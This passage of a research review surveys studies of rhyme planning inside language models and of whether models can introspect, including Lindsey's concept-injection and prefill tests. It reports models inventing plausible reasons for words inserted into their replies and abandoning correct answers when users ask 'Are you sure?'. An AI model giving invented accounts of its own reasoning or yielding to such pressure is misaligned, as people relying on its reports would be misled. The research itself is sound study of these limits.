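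The signal also grew with model size. In Gemma-3, a probe at the line break beat one at the first word of the second line by 11 percentage points in the 1B model and by 38 in the 27B model. The line-break probe also had a clear advantage in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models. From the probes alone, large models in all three families would seem to plan their rhymes at the line break.

Ma and Rui then used patching on two prompts that differed in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied a hidden state from the "fear" run into the "fright" run. If the model then ended its second line with a word like "appear", the state had carried the rhyme. The table shows how often this happened when they replaced the states at every layer, either at the last word or at the line break.

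| Model | Last word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Changing the state at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma-3-27B. The other models kept using the last word of the first line as they wrote, although in the larger ones probes could read the rhyme from the state at the line break. Copying in states from an unrelated sentence, or replacing the state with zeros, almost never produced the new rhyme, so disruption alone doesn't explain the effect.

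Replacing the internal state of Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time showed the influence moving from the last word to the line break. In the early layers, replacing the state at the last word had a large effect, while replacing it at the line break had none. Around layer 30 of 62, the effect at the last word dropped sharply and the effect at the line break rose, reaching 63% at layer 33. That figure is quite uncertain (48% to 78%) because the test used only five pairs of prompts, with results for individual pairs ranging from 40% to 90%.

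Attention must carry the information between the two positions, through many separate units called heads. Ma and Rui ranked the heads by how strongly they attend from the line break to the last word. Replacing the outputs of the top three had almost no effect, but replacing those of the top five produced the new rhyme 46% of the time. In a stricter test, they changed only what these five heads had picked up from the last word. This produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole state at the best layer. Changing randomly chosen heads had no effect.

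These experiments measure only the rhyme. The printed prompts also include the first three words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", which leaves the model fewer words in which to prepare for the rhyme. The results therefore show forward planning at the line break in Gemma-3-27B, but they don't show whether the plan affected the rest of the line.

It is unclear why this one model differs. Gemma treats the comma and the line break as separate tokens, while Qwen and Llama combine them. That can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller Gemma-3 models also separate them and showed no effect. Size can't be the whole explanation either, because Llama-3 70B is much larger and also showed no effect.

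### A disagreement about what counts as a plan

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes implicit planning as universal, which sounds like the opposite conclusion. It reports implicit planning in all 23 models tested. These were base and instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

They steered with the difference between two average states, as Maczan did for disclaimers. To turn a rhyme with "sick" into a rhyme with "pain", for example, they subtracted the average state for "sick" lines from the average for "pain" lines, multiplied the result by 1.5, and added it at a single token near the end of the first line. Because they changed only one token's state, the result is easier to interpret than those of the experiments that steered format or answer length at every token. For each model, they used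 the layer and position with the largest effect. In nearly all the models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed.

Steering usually worked best at the last word of the first line. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B, and Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma 2. The two studies therefore agree wherever they measured the same thing. Ma and Rui also repeated their test with steering and got the same pattern as with patching, so the choice of method doesn't explain the different conclusions.

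Maar and colleagues count a change at the last word as a change of plan, while Ma and Rui do not. But a rhyming model has to take the sound from the last word whether or not it plans ahead. If steering makes "brick" look like a word that rhymes with "pain", even a model that chooses its rhyme at the final moment will look back and choose "rain". Editing the prompt would have much the same effect. Ma and Rui's stricter test is therefore better for deciding whether a model forms a plan of its own.

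Maar and colleagues have evidence that models prepare for the rhyme, wherever they store the information. After "And stood for years, enduring", Gemma 2 9B normally favours "every trick". When steered towards a rhyme with "pain", it favours "sun and rain", so the rhyme already affects its choice of "sun", two words before the end. In four examples like this, two attention heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the change in the model's preference. These heads attend to both the last word and the line break.

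The paper's main test of backward planning is regeneration. It removes the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then has the model complete the second line. If that line was leading up to a particular rhyme, the model should often produce the rhyme without seeing the first line. All 23 models did so more often than chance. They produced the new rhyme from lines written under steering about as often as they produced the original rhyme from ordinary lines.

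This seems to contradict Hanna and Ameisen, who found little backward planning in Qwen-3 couplets. The results may differ because Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in the prompt and continued steering. The model therefore had another source for the rhyme, so any help from the wording of the second line would be harder to detect than in a test that removes the first line.

It is also consistent with a model that doesn't plan. Such a model can keep writing until a rhyming word happens to fit, and end the line there. The words before the rhyme will then suit it better than they would by chance, although the model didn't choose them to lead to it. A test with a fixed number of words in each line would reduce this problem. The shift from "every" to "sun" is better evidence, because it shows that the rhyme affected an earlier word choice.

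In another experiment, Maar and colleagues blocked Gemma 3 27B's attention to the last word, to the line break, or to both. The model could no longer rhyme well with both blocked. It still could with only one blocked, although its lines led up to the rhyme best when it could attend to both. So the line break can determine the rhyme in this model, as Ma and Rui found, but the model can rhyme without attending to it, which complicates the idea of a single planning site.

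Most of this planning is for a sound rather than a specific word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer the models between "night" and "light", which rhyme, the probability of the chosen word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. They suggest that planning for specific words may emerge in larger models such as Haiku.

Maar and colleagues also found planning in question answering. They used pairs of nouns such as "elephant" and "whale", and steered each model towards the other noun near the end of the question. In all 23 models, the choice between "a" and "an" shifted to suit the new noun. This agrees with Hanna and Ameisen's results in Qwen-3 but extends to smaller models. The effect may have appeared in smaller models partly because Maar and colleagues measured whether steering could shift the article at all, while Hanna and Ameisen first tested whether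 the models could choose it correctly by themselves.

In a small test, researchers asked Gemma 3 27B how many of 7 keys are left after 4 are lost. Steering towards "1" made the model write "is" in 93% of its answers and "1" in 58%. When the researchers inserted "is" without steering, the model never wrote "1", so the steering must have changed something about the number as well as the verb.

### From one word to a whole answer

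These experiments give better evidence of planning than any probe, but they change only a rhyme, a noun or a number. None of them changed two separate later points by altering a single internal state, or reversed the order of the two points. Rhyme experiments can't show whether a model plans order, because the form of the couplet already puts the rhyme at the end of the line.

The distance between the plan and the planned word is also short. The planned noun comes one word after the article, and Ma and Rui's rhymes come about eight tokens after the line break. The third point of an ordinary chat answer may come a hundred or more tokens after the answer begins. Haiku's plan covered a full line, but Hanna and Ameisen found only occasional plans for short phrases in a 14B model. A model could plan each sentence this way and still choose its next point only when it reaches it.

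Models also don't seem to have a general planning mechanism that would carry over from couplets to explanations. The attention heads that transfer the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B contribute little when it answers questions. Hanna and Ameisen think models learn to plan piecemeal, in the tasks where planning most improves their predictions. A rhyme depends on the words before it, so preparing for it is useful. A list of benefits and risks can usually continue well whichever point came first, so a model may gain little from settling the order early.

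Planning may depend on how a model is trained. During pre-training, the model always continues text that someone else wrote. If it fails to prepare for "accountant" and would have written "a", the training text still supplies the correct "an" for the next step. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own output encourages planning more, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes. Chat models get a lot of this training, and most of the models in these studies are far smaller than the ones people now use. Later experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 also changed planned rhymes but, like the earlier ones, tested only single lines. We therefore can't infer much from the weak planning in Qwen-3 about how the largest models produce a whole answer.

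The couplets suggest where to look for a template. Llama-3 70B and Gemma-3-27B can both write a rhyming line, but Llama keeps drawing on the last word of the first line, while Gemma also uses information gathered at the line break. Similarly, one chat model might form an outline at the end of the prompt, while another might draw on the question again for each new point.

In Hanna and Ameisen's test of the animal stories, swapping the model's internal state at the end of the prompt seldom produced the other story's animal. The opening sentence was still in the prompt, so the model could have drawn on it again when it chose an animal. The information might also have been spread over several earlier tokens, which the swap did not change. This result therefore counts against a plan stored only at the end of the prompt, but the model might still have chosen the animal before it began to write.

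## Whether models can report their own plans and dispositions

When asked, a chatbot will readily generate an explanation of why it organised an answer as it did, which may include a claim that it had the outline from the start. Even if true, this claim is not evidence of the model's internal state before it wrote, because the finished answer is already part of the conversation and anyone could work out an outline from it.

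Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for a report to demonstrate introspection:

1. Accuracy: the report is true.
2. Grounding: the report depends causally on the internal state, so a different state would have led to a different report.
3. Internality: this influence doesn't pass through text that the model has already written.
4. Metacognitive representation: the model represents the fact that it is in the state, and doesn't just turn an impulse into words.

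A model's statement that it is a language model meets the first condition but may not meet the second, because its developers may have trained it to write exactly that. A model's claim about a past outline fails the third condition if the model infers the outline from its own answer. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, doesn't test the fourth condition directly and calls this an important limitation.

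### Estimating the length of an answer

Dong and colleagues asked models to estimate how many tokens their answers would take, and compared the estimates with predictions from their own probes. The post-trained models gave a number before answering, while the base models first saw examples with the lengths filled in. The researchers checked each estimate against the length of an answer from a separate run, in which they didn't ask for an estimate. The separate run matters because a model that has just written an estimate of 200 tokens might adjust its answer to fit.

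The base models' estimates had a rank correlation of almost zero with the true lengths. Most of the post-trained models did only slightly better, and much worse than the probes. Dong and colleagues infer that hidden states contain more information about the coming answer than the models can report.

Rank correlation depends only on which answers are longer than others, so models misjudging how much text a token covers can't fully explain the gap. But the comparison favours the probes, which learned from many labelled examples, while the post-trained models received none. The shortened answers in the probes' test sets may also have helped them. The probes may have relied on the type of question, in which case the models might have had no estimate of length to report. The main models in the study date from 2023 and 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

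It would be fairer to test a model that has been trained to report on itself. Researchers trained larger models this way, but the models still couldn't predict some properties, including length, any better than by always giving the most common answer.

### Training a model to predict itself

That result comes from Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, who wanted to know whether a model has information about itself that an outside observer lacks. Their main comparison works like this:

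1. Give Llama 3.1 70B a short task, such as continuing a list of animals, and record its answer.
2. Train Llama to answer questions about such answers, for example what the second character of its response would be.
3. Train GPT-4o on the same number and mix of questions about Llama's answers.
4. Test both models' predictions of Llama on kinds of task that didn't appear in this training.

The questions are about a property of the answer rather than the answer itself, because otherwise Llama could ignore the hypothetical wording and just do the task. Neither model could write out reasoning before it replied.

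Llama predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the stronger model overall, predicted Llama's answers correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own answers correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. Before this training, GPT-4o predicted its own answers correctly only 32.6% of the time, so the ability had to be trained.

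The predictions also followed changes in behaviour. Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own answers and trained it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new examples of self-prediction. This changed how it did the tasks. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new ones 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7% of the time, so it wasn't just repeating memorised facts about itself.

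Another test bears directly on repeated sampling. Suppose a model asked for an animal answers "cat" in 60% of runs, "bear" in 30% and "bat" in 10%. When asked for the second character of its response, a perfectly calibrated model would give "a" a probability of 70%. On a task of this kind, Llama's probabilities were off by 23.0 percentage points on average before it was trained to predict its own behavior, and by 8.7 points afterward. A different model trained to predict Llama's behavior was off by 21.3 points. The training examples contained only Llama's most likely answer to each prompt, so they gave no direct information about how often it would choose the alternatives.

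Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. If a model is asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it might internally compute "Fuji" and then pick out the "u". *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that this would draw on information that can't be recovered from the prompt. But a model that starts simulating itself when someone asks a hypothetical question isn't reporting a plan it already had.

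Simulation would also explain the limits of this ability. When asked for the third word of its output, the trained GPT-4o did no better than always guessing the most common answer. The trained models also failed to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of the main character in a story. Binder and colleagues suspect that a model can't simulate a long response in the single pass before its reply. An answer template sets the points of a long response and their order, so the successes with short answers don't suggest that a model could report one.

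The failures also don't rule out such a template. Dong's probes predicted the animal in an upcoming story better than chance, so a model may have information of that kind without being able to report it. But the two studies used different models and stories, and a probe on Llama or GPT-4o might also have failed.

### Is it special access or resemblance?

Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, doubt that better self-prediction demonstrates introspection. A model may predict itself best only because no other model is as similar to it. Binder's team reversed the two models' roles, which shows that neither is just the better predictor in general. This doesn't address the objection, because each model is still most similar to itself.

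To test for special access, Song and colleagues asked models with no extra training about grammar and likely next words, then compared the replies with the probabilities the models assigned to the text. A model's replies matched its own probabilities fairly closely, but Lindsey reports that the team found the match no closer than the model's similarity to itself would predict.

Models often change a correct answer when a user asks "Are you sure?". In one of Binder's own experiments, Llama learned to predict whether hints and follow-up questions of this sort would sway it. Its accuracy was 74.5%, well above the 50% baseline, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour with 76.5% accuracy. Llama's predictions therefore gave no sign of special access to its own dispositions.

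*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) therefore proposes a stricter standard, under which a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method available to an outsider that takes as little computation. In the paper's test, a model writes a sentence at a high or low sampling temperature and then judges which it was. If the sentence is bizarre, the model can guess that the temperature was high, but so can any other model that reads it. Compared with other models' judgements, the models' judgements of their own temperature didn't meet the standard. A model's report of its outline would also fail if the model inferred the outline from its finished answer, because another model could do the same.

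There is better evidence for reports about stable tendencies. In an experiment described in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, researchers trained two models to give particular weights to the features of each option when making choices, then asked them for the weights. Further training on accurate reports improved the models' descriptions of weights they had before the experiment, in areas the training hadn't covered. The correlation between reported and actual weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in one model and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the other. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also claims that models have special access to their own arbitrary preferences, which they couldn't learn from general knowledge.

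A model might in the same way be able to report a habit of putting benefits before risks. But the report would describe what the model usually does, and a model can do something reliably without representing a plan to do it each time.

### Did the model mean to say that?

Lindsey tested reports about intention by changing the hidden states that the reports should depend on. The experiment uses Claude models and takes four steps:

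1. Show the model a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and ask which word comes to mind.
2. Instead of letting it answer, insert an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its reply. Developers call this a prefill.
3. Ask, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"
4. Repeat the conversation with a representation of "bread" added to the hidden states at the original sentence, before the inserted reply.

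The representation comes from a simple subtraction:

v = state for "Tell me about bread" − average state for the same request about 100 other words

Both terms are states at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts on the subject. Lindsey multiplies v by a strength between 1 and 16 and adds the result at one layer.

Without the added representation, the models usually apologised or called the word an accident. With it, Claude Opus 4.1 claimed much more often that it had meant to write the word. The effect peaked at a layer slightly over halfway through the model. It was strongest in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, but many of the other models showed it to some degree.

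Lindsey used 50 random pairs of sentences and words, with two controls. One added the representation of a different word, to check that the effect depended on a match with the inserted reply. The other added the right representation only at the follow-up question, which produced no similar effect. The model's judgement therefore depends on states from before the reply, which is evidence of grounding. The visible text is the same in both versions, so the model can't have based the difference on its own output.

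It is less clear that those states record an intention. The model might store a prediction of its reply and later check the inserted word against it, or it might work out only when questioned which word the sentence would have brought to mind. Lindsey describes these two possibilities as ends of a spectrum. Adding "bread" to the states at the sentence could mislead the model in either case, because information about the sentence reaches later tokens only through those states. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence accurately, but a model can do that while associating the sentence with bread.

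When Opus 4.1 judged a word to be its own, it also made up a reason why the sentence had suggested the word. In one case it confidently gave a plausible explanation, and in another it backed away from its explanation when it sounded odd. So even if a chatbot's claim "I meant to write that" depends on an earlier state, its explanation of why may be invented.

In a separate experiment, Lindsey told models that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether they noticed one. This tests a different ability from the prefill experiment, so its success rate doesn't apply there. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 noticed and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials, and in 100 trials without an injection it never claimed to detect one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection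 from its own reply. Base models often claimed to notice injections that hadn't happened, and none had a success rate above its false-alarm rate.

Lindsey stresses that models usually fail, that injected concepts never occur in ordinary use, and that each experiment used only one or a few prompts. The two abilities were most sensitive to changes at different layers, so they probably rely on separate and perhaps narrow mechanisms. All the models tested were older than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer ones may do better or worse.

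Later work shows that models can use many other cues to detect inserted text. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that detection depends heavily on the wording of the question. Having another model rephrase the inserted reasoning made Anthropic's models much more likely to detect it, so style is an important cue. Warning models in advance raised detection but also produced more false alarms. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), the instructions to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct suggest looking for an abrupt change of style or an opening in someone else's voice. Those signs are in the visible text, so a correct verdict alone wouldn't show that the model had consulted an earlier intention.

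*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* also suggests that models often return to their usual preferences after an inserted passage, even when they don't identify it as inserted. We would expect something similar if a model had a stored plan for its answer: it would return to its usual points after an odd opening. But a general preference could have the same effect without any plan for the particular answer.

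### Giving one model's self-description to another

A self-description could also be useful without being introspective, if readers could learn from it how the model behaves. In *The Quine Test*, Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) had ten models write descriptions of themselves, then put each description in another model's prompt to see whether that model would make the same choices as the one described. The title refers to a quine, a program that prints its own code.

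The choices came from 110 questions with two options each, for example whether to put a memorable rounded figure in a headline or the exact one. Each model normally answered every question four times, twice with the options in each order. The fidelity score compares how often two models chose each option:

F = 1 − average over the questions of JSD(p, q)

Here p is the share of the author's answers that chose a given option, and q is the other model's share. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different the two distributions are:

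JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

H is the uncertainty of a two-way choice, in bits. If the author always picks the first option and the other model picks it half the time, their average share for that option is 0.75, and H(0.75) is 0.81. The author's uncertainty is 0 and the other model's is 1, for a mean of 0.5. The divergence is therefore 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31, and the question contributes 1 − 0.31 = 0.69 to the average across questions. A question contributes 1 if the two shares are identical, and 0 if one model always picks the first option and the other always picks the second.

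Unrelated models that had read nothing about each other scored about 0.89 on average, while a model tested again scored 0.979 against its own earlier answers. These scores are not percentages of matching answers. A useful description should raise the score of the model that reads it towards 0.979.

In one example, DeepSeek-V3 wrote a description of about 500 words and GLM-4.5-Air received it. GLM's fidelity to DeepSeek was 0.886 with a generic prompt and 0.831 with the description:

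gain = 0.831 − 0.886 = −0.055

The 95% interval runs from −0.099 to −0.015, so the description made GLM less like the model that wrote it. A new instance of DeepSeek that read the same text scored 0.929, much higher than GLM. It would have resembled DeepSeek closely without a description, and reading one probably made it less similar, so its higher score doesn't mean that it made better use of the text.

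The table gives the average change for several kinds of text.

| Text in the other model's prompt | Average change in fidelity |
|---|---|
| Author's answers to all 110 test questions | +0.097 |
| Author's answers to the other half of the questions | −0.008 |
| Author's self-description, about 500 words | −0.018 |
| Unrelated prose of similar length | −0.010 |
| Preference policy assigned to the author | +0.198 |
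| Self-description the author wrote under that policy | +0.185 |

The rows for ordinary self-descriptions and unrelated prose cover all ten models, and the other rows cover three. Ordinary self-descriptions gave no average gain, whether they were 100 or 2,000 words long and whether or not the author knew another model would use them. For every version placed in the system prompt, Babu and colleagues put the upper bound on the average gain below 0.01.

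When the prompt listed the author's answers, the other models' fidelity reached between 0.955 and 0.960 in three separate groups of models. So a prompt can change a model's choices enough to reproduce another model's profile. But this kind of prompt works much like an answer key, and the model doesn't need to understand anything about the author to follow it.

The policies are a better comparison. Each was an instruction of about 150 words to favour, for instance, caution, human oversight and consensus. A model following the policy wrote a description of itself, and other models given only this description adopted most of the same preferences. Models can therefore act on a general description of someone's values.

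Here, though, the author's prompt stated its preferences, and the author may simply have restated them. The other models also started further from the target, at about 0.68 instead of 0.86, which left more room for improvement. Babu and colleagues don't claim to know which difference explains why the ordinary descriptions failed.

### Why a failed transfer doesn't prove a description false

If a self-description doesn't help another model predict the author's choices, that doesn't show the description is inaccurate. The clearest reason is in the second row of the table, where listing 50 to 57 of the author's recorded answers to other questions produced no detectable average gain, even though those answers are true by construction.

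A true description may also be too general. A model could correctly write that it values accuracy and clear communication, but this wouldn't settle whether to round the figure in the headline. A model reading the description has to fill such gaps from its own habits. Each model reacted to descriptions in much the same way whoever had written them. When Babu and colleagues checked which of two possible authors a model had moved further towards, it was the true author in 46 of 96 comparisons, about what guessing would give.

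Reading a description can also change a model's behaviour in ways unrelated to the description's accuracy. When models read descriptions they had written, their average fidelity to their own earlier answers fell from 0.979 to 0.918. It fell to 0.926 when they read another model's description, and fell less, to between 0.943 and 0.954, when they read unrelated prose of similar length. A first-person description with rules about what to refuse may make a model answer differently even if every statement in it is true.

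A successful transfer wouldn't prove introspection either. Babu and colleagues gave records of one model's choices to that model and to two others, and all three could write descriptions from them. In the version with the most reliable records, the model's own descriptions scored 0.852 when it read them back, and the others' scored 0.846. The researchers detected no advantage from being the model described.

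The test covers choices between two short options, so it can't show whether a model correctly describes how it organises its answers. It does show that a fluent self-description may be a poor guide to behaviour. The recurring themes in the chatbots' therapy sessions could be just as stable, yet just as unhelpful for predicting what the models would do next.
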